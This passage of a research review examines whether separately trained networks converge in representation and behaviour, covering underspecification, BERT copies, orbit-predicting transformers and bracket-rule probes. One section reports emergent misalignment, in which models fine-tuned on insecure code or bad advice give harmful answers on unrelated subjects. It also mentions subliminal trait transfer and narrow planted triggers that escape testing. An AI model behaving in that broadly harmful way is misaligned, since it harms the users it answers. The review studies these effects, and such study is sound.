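Whether these networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail we include in the description. They all use several circles to narrow down the answer, but they may combine the two numbers differently, and even two training runs of the same network may use different circles. A vague enough description, such as "it adds the numbers and takes the remainder", would fit every network that works, so an abstract description is only useful if it predicts something. McCracken's description predicts how many circles a network needs, and the distinction between clock and pizza predicts which sums will go wrong if we remove some of the circles. Someone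 who wants to edit a particular network also has to know which circles it uses.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Nobody can write down the algorithm for most of what a language model does. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without doing so. They make variants of a model by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task, then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of the original model than to those of a second model. The two models score 1 if the variants are no closer to the original than to the second model, and 0 if they are always closer to the original.

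They first tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. The test distinguished all six. Pairs of sorting methods scored an average of 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting method averaged 0.01, so the scores also reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

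Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a coin to", where the next word should be "Tom". Other researchers had analysed this task by hand and found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. The averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13. This suggests that real language models can solve the same simple task in different ways, and that an analysis of a small Pythia model may apply to a large one. But Sun and Toneva relied on the earlier analyses to know which components they could safely alter, so their test doesn't yet replace analysis by hand.

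### Why one function allows many representations

A short proof shows why equal outputs tell us so little about the inside of a linear network. Such a network, with two layers, computes W₂W₁x. Braun and colleagues start from the fact that for any matrix G with an inverse,

W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)

The network on the right has hidden activity GW₁x instead of W₁x, but its output is the same for every input. Because there are infinitely many choices of G, the same function has infinitely many representations.

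Suppose the task is to output x₁ − x₂. Network A has hidden activity (x₁, x₂) and outgoing weights (1, −1). Network B has hidden activity (x₁ + x₂, 0.1x₂) and outgoing weights (1, −20). Both compute x₁ − x₂ exactly. Network A represents the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with perpendicular patterns, while network B represents them with the nearly identical patterns (1, 0) and (1, 0.1).

Network B is fragile, though. If its incoming weight of 0.1 drifts to 0.15, its output for (0, 1) changes from −1 to −2. The same drift of 0.05 in a weight of network A changes the output by at most 0.05. In general, if random errors E₁ and E₂ affect the two sets of weights, the output is wrong by

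E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x

The first term grows with the hidden activity and the second with the outgoing weights, so a network that has to withstand such errors must keep both small. Braun and colleagues prove that this leaves only one hidden geometry, apart from rotations and reflections. Noise ξ in the inputs doesn't constrain the geometry, because it changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, and G cancels out of the product W₂W₁. The same is true of errors on new data.

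A penalty on the squares of the weights also removes the freedom. The squared weights add up to 4 in network A and to about 403 in network B. The lowest possible total is 2.83, which a network can reach with one active neuron that computes 0.84(x₁ − x₂). This network gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) opposite activity, matching their opposite outputs in the task. Developers often use weight penalties, and the randomness of small-batch training also favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. Ordinary training therefore probably removes much of this freedom, but these pressures may be too weak to remove all of it.

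In a ReLU network trained to classify handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues could also rearrange the hidden activity without changing the predicted class of any training image.

### Tidy and fractured solutions

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that gradient descent often reaches a disorganised solution even when a tidy one exists. Their evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where small neural networks drew pictures. People chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Kumar and colleagues converted these networks into ordinary layered ones and trained others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

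The bred and trained networks produced closely matching pictures but differed inside. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the bred networks as "unified and factored", meaning that separate parts handle separate aspects of the picture and the network reuses those parts. The trained networks spread each aspect over many neurons that also took part in unrelated aspects, which Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. Small changes to the trained networks' weights tended to break the picture up incoherently.

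Do and colleagues looked for conditions under which gradient descent reaches the tidier kind of solution. They changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. A network's score was the share of weights that passed this test. When they repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and trained the rest further, one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and developed clearer, more symmetrical parts. When they removed the same number of weights by three standard methods, the resulting networks all scored zero. The best depth varied from picture to picture, and the score fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

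So gradient descent can find partly organised solutions, but it did not do so here by default. It is hard to tell how far this applies to language models, because each of these networks learned only one picture and never had to handle new inputs. Unlike the networks trained by gradient descent, the bred networks had their weights repeatedly mutated, so evolution may have favoured networks that tolerate such changes. In Braun's proof, this same pressure determines the representation.

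### Does training history leave a trace?

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether a network's early training is still detectable after later training has brought its accuracy to a normal level. Each experiment used two identical copies of a small convolutional network. One copy learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

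In 16 of 20 pairs, the copies reached accuracies above 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. At that point they gave different answers to 3.06% of the test images, and their representations differed by 0.139, measured as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 shared updates, this difference was 0.190 at the end, and the copies disagreed on 2.93% of images. Each copy got about 1.6% wrong, so the two copies in a pair mostly made different mistakes.

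The difference also appeared when both copies saw all ten digits from the start but in different orientations. It was smaller with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that still passes a weak signal when its input is negative. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every image gets no gradient and can stay inactive, so such neurons may preserve part of the network's training history. However, any small early difference can make two training runs diverge. To attribute the effect to task order, one would have to compare these pairs with pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but saw the images in different sequences.

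Mutlu also trained new classifiers on the frozen representations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, these classifiers did almost equally well on both copies, so the two representations contained much the same information about the digits, arranged differently.

Training history also affects subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the trait, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model.

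A simplified version of their proof shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the first model (the "teacher") then moves by a small amount δ. Its output on some input changes by about Jδ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the second model (the "student") takes one gradient step towards that output, using squared error, its weights move by

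η JᵀJδ

Multiplying this step by the teacher's entry by entry and adding up the results gives η|Jδ|², which is never negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, its own slopes replace Jᵀ in the formula, and the total can have either sign. The proof covers only small steps, so for longer training the evidence comes from experiments. Still, it shows that what a model learns from a dataset can depend on its weights in ways we can't see from its behaviour on similar data.

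### Do language models reason alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently.

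The drop is large, but it is only indirect evidence about reasoning because the experiment compared patterns of activity, not the steps that produced them. Late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so their activity could diverge even if they used the same method. The high score for early layers is not strong evidence of shared learning either. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Every model also had more neurons per layer than there were questions, which tends to inflate CKA.

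A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model's answers were correct with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. A more direct test removed the information about correctness that the probes had picked up, which changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers. The models therefore made little use of this information, although the removal may have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

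Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must use similar ones, whereas other questions can be answered correctly in several ways. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs testing on other subjects with few correct methods, such as formal logic.

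### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins proposed a general version of this idea in 2024 and called it the contravariance principle. If fewer networks can solve a hard task than an easy one, the networks that solve the hard one should be more alike. Huang, Singh and colleagues tested this principle on 3,400 recurrent networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). In one of their four tasks, a network had to remember the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels, which requires 8 memory states for 3 channels and 256 for 8 channels.

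For each version of a task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different starting weights until they reached a similar loss. They compared the networks' weights, how their internal activity changed over time, and their errors on trials longer than those in training. They also varied "feature learning", which is how much training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on its random initial ones.

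| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The first row supports the principle for internal activity but not for weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a harder task moves the weights further from their random starting points, so the weights of different networks end up further apart. The second row shows that more similar activity in training does not guarantee more similar behaviour elsewhere. The result for larger networks holds only if the amount of feature learning stays the same. In ordinary training, a wider network may learn fewer new features, which has the opposite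 effect. The last column compares only the size of each network's error, so networks with equal errors could still have failed in different ways.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons match, apart from their order and scale. The first theorem shows that if two layers are weakly aligned both before and after a nonlinear step, the neurons that matter to the task must be strongly aligned. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a kink, so if the layers still match after the nonlinear step, their kinks must match too.

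Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and m the smallest number that any network of that design needs to solve the task to the required loss. Then the share of matching neurons is at least

m / d

In a layer of 100 neurons, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match if the task requires 80 neurons, but only that at least 10% match if it requires 10. A harder task here means one with a larger m.

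Under the second theorem, if two networks have weakly aligned outputs and contain no redundant neurons, their earlier layers are almost always strongly aligned too. Weights drawn at random would have zero probability of producing an exception. But trained weights are not drawn at random, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that they have not ruled out the possibility that training favours the exceptions.

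This is compatible with Braun's proof. We can insert G freely between two linear layers, but if a ReLU acts on each neuron between them, mixing the neurons usually changes the function. The remaining freedom in ReLU networks comes largely from duplicated or unused neurons, which the second theorem excludes. The two XOR networks from earlier don't contradict the theorem, because four isolated inputs aren't enough to determine where each neuron's kink lies.

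In transformers, the theorems cover the attention heads and the neurons in the ordinary layers, but not the individual coordinates of the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Two models' running totals could hold the same information but be rotated relative to each other, which fits the success of rotations in *Plato's Key*.

A more important limit for the question of convergence is that the theorems assume matching outputs when they show that minimal networks must be alike inside. Two networks with the same average loss can still give different answers, as Mutlu's pairs did. When the outputs match only approximately, the guarantee weakens with each layer further back, because the possible error is multiplied by a constant at each layer. If that constant were 2, a small output error could grow 32-fold over five layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for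 real architectures.

We also don't know how close real networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that larger language models keep reaching lower losses, so the additional neurons must be useful. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't tell us how many neurons a given layer needs. They suggest estimating that number by narrowing the layer and retraining the network. If the loss stays the same with half the neurons, then m is at most half of d, and the first theorem can guarantee a match for at most half of that layer.

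## When do networks that pass the same tests behave differently elsewhere?

The theorems about matching neurons assume that two networks give the same outputs, but developers can check this only on the inputs they try. They usually use a held-out test, which can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on all data from the same source as the training data.

Suppose a network has to report a room's temperature from the readings x₁ and x₂ of two thermometers that have always hung side by side. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since the two readings are equal in every example, any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss. The slope of the loss is also the same for both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and keeps their initial difference. Starting weights of (0.6, −0.2) therefore end at (0.9, 0.1), and starting weights of (−0.2, 0.6) end at (0.1, 0.9).

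The two networks agree on every training example and every held-out example. If someone moves a thermometer and the readings become 1 and −1, one network outputs 0.8 and the other −0.8. No amount of data from the old arrangement would help, but a single example with unequal readings would. A penalty on large weights would bring both networks to weights of (0.5, 0.5). They would then agree with each other, but both would be wrong if only the first thermometer was still in the room.

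Small disagreements between networks can also grow with distance from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes why this happens in ReLU networks. Their outputs consist of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues forever. Suppose two networks have learned to square numbers up to 4, and their last pieces have slopes of 7.5 and 8. They nearly agree at 4, but at 100 they differ by about 48, and both give less than 800 when the answer is 10,000.

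### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. The paper separates this from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong rule scores best on the data. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the labels, so we would expect every well-trained network to use them. Under underspecification, a better rule would score just as well, and whether training finds it depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

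One example is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but by the usual formula the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. Epidemiologists can choose between them using outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

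### A hundred copies of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier. On held-out examples, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

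McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences where a common shortcut fails. A network can often get the right answer by checking whether the first sentence contains every word of the second, but by that rule "The doctor visited the lawyer" wrongly implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. On some sentences with a phrase like "behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

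The copies behaved alike in some cases. None scored above 4% on questions about passive sentences, such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. A developer who compared all 100 copies would have found almost no disagreement on these questions.

Juneja and colleagues later sorted these classifiers into clusters separated by regions of high loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that sorting them by their accuracy on sentences with shared words gives essentially the same groups, so the variation reflects more than luck on a few hard sentences.

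### Images, hospitals and stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation well beyond grammar. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, both in percentage points.

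| Test images | ResNet-50: average | Spread | BiT: average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary accuracy said little about which copies would do well on the altered images.

The medical results are less certain because the samples were smaller. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test, but there were only 287 such images. Copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied in their accuracy on different skin types, though chance could explain most of this variation.

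A better example is a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of patients' data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Two networks that differed only in their random seed then changed many of their decisions, but the changes in one network were mostly for different patients or times than the changes in the other. A network trained without the timestamps did equally well on the ordinary test, so developers could have removed the dependence on the hospital's routine without losing accuracy if they had known about it.

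To test language models, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected results on tests like this one.

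### Does scale shrink the spread?

Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images of objects in unusual settings. Pairs of BiT copies, which are larger, disagreed on 6% and 25%. This partly suggests that larger networks differ less, but the BiT copies shared their pretraining, which should make them more alike whatever their size. On images with altered contrast, the spread was wider among the BiT copies, though ResNet-50 was so inaccurate on these images that its copies had little room to differ.

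A larger model can vary more between training runs than a smaller one, even on ordinary test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Without the noise from the limited test set, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. The difference is probably due more to unstable fine-tuning than to size itself.

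In the thermometer case, extra weights would not supply the missing example, but a larger and more varied dataset might. Scaling up should therefore remove a difference between networks when the new data happen to include cases where they disagree. Measuring the differences that remain in the largest current models would require several complete pretraining runs, which would be very expensive.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

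A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

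The test, called an "inductive bias probe", gave the trained model a small amount of data on a new task and checked how it filled in the rest. Unlike an ordinary probe, it did not read the network's activity.

In a simpler experiment using the same method, models read lists of moves along a line with five positions. Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled lists, repeating this 100 times with new labels. A model that tracks position should give the same label to lists that end in the same place, and often different labels to lists that end in different places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet both models scored perfectly on the original test, which checked whether the next move they predicted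 was legal.

For the orbits, the new task was to predict the force on a planet. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different nonsensical formulas, including one that used the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

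In the formula search, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each system they tested, which left only the distance to vary. This addresses the possible objection that no model could work out the force from positions alone, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit.

They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the missing numbers. Most of the results were poor. But they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

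Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the first model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Making the codes longer hardly helped. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates, with some noise added during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

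next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are therefore enough if the model computes the acceleration. When the transformer was given only two, a probe could read the force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.999), but the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When it was given 100 positions, a probe could read the shape (0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). The model given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton.

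The ellipse-fitter also predicted orbits more accurately, because errors in single positions affect it less, so anyone choosing by test score would pick it. But if a passing star pushed a planet off its ellipse, we expect the fitted curve would make its predictions wrong. Once the star had gone, a model that calculates forces could at least continue correctly from the last two positions. Liu and colleagues suspect something similar but did not test it. Their probes also show only what information a model contains, and both models contained some of each kind.

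### When separate runs choose the same harmful rule

Separately trained models can also fail in the same way, as they do in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it. Other researchers got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in three families of models, including models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

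A model trained on bad medical advice could learn at least two rules. It could give harmful answers only about medicine, or about everything. Both rules produce harmful answers to held-out medical questions, so testing on those questions can't distinguish them. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* shows that models can learn the narrow rule. When training included a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for changing the model's answers on other subjects, the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

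*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that training without that penalty favours the broad rule because that solution is more stable and more efficient. Roughly, its loss rises less when the weights are disturbed, and it reaches a low loss with a smaller change to the model.

A toy calculation shows how efficiency could determine whether fine-tuning makes a model harmful on every subject or only on medical questions. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts two numbers, a and b, that start at zero. Raising a makes every answer more harmful, while b acts only through the model's signal that a question is medical, which is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for others. The harm on medical questions is then a + 0.5b, and the training target is 1. The broad rule reaches it with a = 1 and b = 0, while the narrow rule needs a larger change, to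 a = 0 and b = 2. Gradient descent raises a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, so 80% of the harm carries over to other subjects. If the medical signal were 2 instead of 0.5, only 20% would. The broad rule dominates in the first case because a affects medical answers more strongly than b does, which may not be true in general.

A reader's comment on the research update suggests another reason. A model with the narrow rule must recognise each medical question. If it misses one in training, it gives the bad answer a very low probability, and the loss on that example is large. A model with the broad rule doesn't run this risk. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning schedules, and none gave better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This result fits either explanation.

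Separate fine-tunes also become alike inside. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found similar directions in the activity of models that had learned from different harmful datasets. To find such a direction, researchers subtract the average activity during acceptable answers from the average during harmful ones. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from any activity pattern h by calculating

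h − (h · v)v

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), doing this at every layer of one model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared parts. They made three versions of a model with 3 billion weights by fine-tuning it on medical, financial or sports advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, whereas randomly chosen sets of five would almost never share even one. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical version, 51% to 13% in the financial version and 42% to 11% in the sports version. Replacing the outputs of random heads had much less effect. These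 figures come from only nine prompts. Because all three versions started from the same model, the results also don't show that models with different pretraining would use matching parts.

The effect may also be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Even the strongly affected models above gave misaligned answers only about half the time. The broad rule is better understood as a tendency that training strengthens than as a fixed policy.

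Still, converging on a shared direction does not make the models safe. A developer who repeated the medical fine-tuning with ten seeds might find that all ten models agreed and be wrongly reassured.

### Would broader tests solve the problem?

Testing revealed all these failures, and wider testing works well for finding differences that someone can name in advance. If two models disagree on 20% of the sentences with swapped subjects, a test of 20 such sentences will miss the difference only about 1% of the time. A few questions about other subjects can reveal emergent misalignment, and images from a new camera can show whether an eye classifier works with it.

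D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one of their language tests was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. Small choices in a test's design can also affect the result. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially change how misaligned a model appears to be. Levine describes an imaginary tool for proving inequalities that passes its held-out test because the test problems use the same standard forms and substitutions as the training problems. Testing it on ten thousand more problems of that kind would not expose its reliance on those forms and substitutions.

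Developers can look for differences they haven't specified in advance by training several copies of a network and collecting the inputs on which the copies disagree. They don't need to know the right answers to do this. But this covers only inputs they already have, and it misses failures that the copies share, such as the BERT models' trouble with passive sentences.

Testing is weakest when a failure needs an unusual combination of conditions. Rare inputs barely affect the average loss, and random tests seldom include them. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave only after one particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. A deliberately planted trigger could be this narrow. Accidental failures probably cover a much wider range of inputs, so testers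 have a better chance of finding them.

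## Can looking inside predict failures that testing misses?

Some failures occur only on inputs that developers don't think to test, and examining a network's weights or activity might reveal them anyway. But looking inside takes more access and work than testing, and a network's outputs already carry a lot of information about its reliability. An internal measure is therefore worth using only if it predicts behaviour on unseen inputs better than the best method that works without looking inside.

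### How far do outputs alone go?

The simplest black-box forecast is that the model with the best score on familiar data will also do best on new data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that this often holds for image classifiers. When they plotted accuracy on new data against accuracy on familiar data, after rescaling both, many different models fell close to one straight line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line".

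Drawing the line requires labels for the new data, which developers often lack. In 2022, Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between models usually follows nearly the same one. Suppose that two models agree on 90% of familiar images and 70% of new ones, while another two agree on 95% and 80%. Agreement on new images then rises by two percentage points for every point it rises on familiar images. If accuracy follows the same line, a model that gets 92% of familiar images right should get about 74% of the new ones right.

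*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of forecasting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differ from the training data. The table shows how closely the forecast ranking of the models correlates with the true ranking for three of these methods. The confidence method counts the new inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on familiar data. The cluster method measures how far apart the network's representations of the predicted categories lie, so it needs access to the network's activity.

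| New data | Agreement | Confidence | Internal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected again by the same procedure | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.323 |
| Small photographs with added corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.903 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.530 | 0.052 | 0.782 |
| Online comments, with a shift in demographics | 0.818 | 0.806 | −0.850 |

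Ranking models by how often they agree with each other works almost perfectly on some data and gets the order roughly backwards on others. One possible reason, seen in the X-ray test, is that poor models can agree more often than better ones. Every patient in that test is ill, so two models that each miss 90% of the patients must give the same wrong answer for at least 80% of them. Two better models that each miss half, but make unrelated mistakes, agree only about half the time.

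The cluster method does well on both sets of medical images but fails badly on the comments. On the tissue slides, a black-box method based on the mix of predicted labels did slightly better (0.796). So the internal measure beats every black-box forecast on only one of these five datasets, the X-rays, and a developer without labels wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

### Which bracket rule did the network learn?

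In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. A network could use a counting rule, which accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or a nesting rule, which also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The task was designed so that scores on familiar data would not show which rule a network had learned.

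| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. On 1,000 strings like the last one in the table, about a quarter followed the counting rule perfectly, while about a tenth followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Some single-layer networks instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Depth, the penalty on large weights, and chance all strongly influenced which rule a network followed. In the most extreme case, changing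 only the starting weights or the order of the data moved a network's score on the unfamiliar strings by over 90 percentage points.

The researchers then looked for signs of the rule in how the networks processed familiar strings. Each attention layer contains several "heads", each with its own distribution of attention over the earlier positions. Since the networks give their answer at the end of the string, Li and colleagues examined where each head's attention went from there. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations if every violation gets more attention than all the other positions, or if every violation gets less attention than all of them.

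The forecast was that a network follows the nesting rule if at least one of its heads tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings where this is possible. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those that met this criterion mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar strings, 68% met the criterion.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with one based only on the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight penalty). The table shows each forecast's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

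| Information used | Networks held out at random | Networks from an untried combination of depth and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For randomly chosen networks, the training settings gave a better forecast than anything inside the network. Their failure in the last column is weak evidence against them, because the networks in each of those comparisons had the same depth and penalty. The only setting that varied was the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The settings therefore show which rule a recipe tends to produce, while the internals help to tell apart separate runs of the same recipe. This is useful because underspecification leaves developers unsure which rule each run has learned.

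Still, the researchers needed the nesting rule to define a violation, and anyone who has thought of that rule can test a few strings like `())(`. The general statistics don't require the rule, but the forecast based on them was trained on networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known.

### Does a good predictor have to be part of the mechanism?

To find out whether the networks relied on these heads, Li and colleagues forced all the attention in a network to spread evenly over earlier positions. In networks with heads that always give violations more attention, this weakened the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, as one would expect. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, give violations more attention only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and less otherwise. In networks with these heads, the change strengthened the nesting rule, so the heads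 had been weakening the rule even though their presence was a sign of it.

This reversal depends on how the researchers sort the heads. It appears when they sort them by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads act differently. The forecast uses behaviour on familiar strings. When the heads were sorted that way, removing either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule, so many of the heads behind the forecast may support the rule.

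A second experiment separates prediction from mechanism more cleanly. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. The models had learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, but the two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

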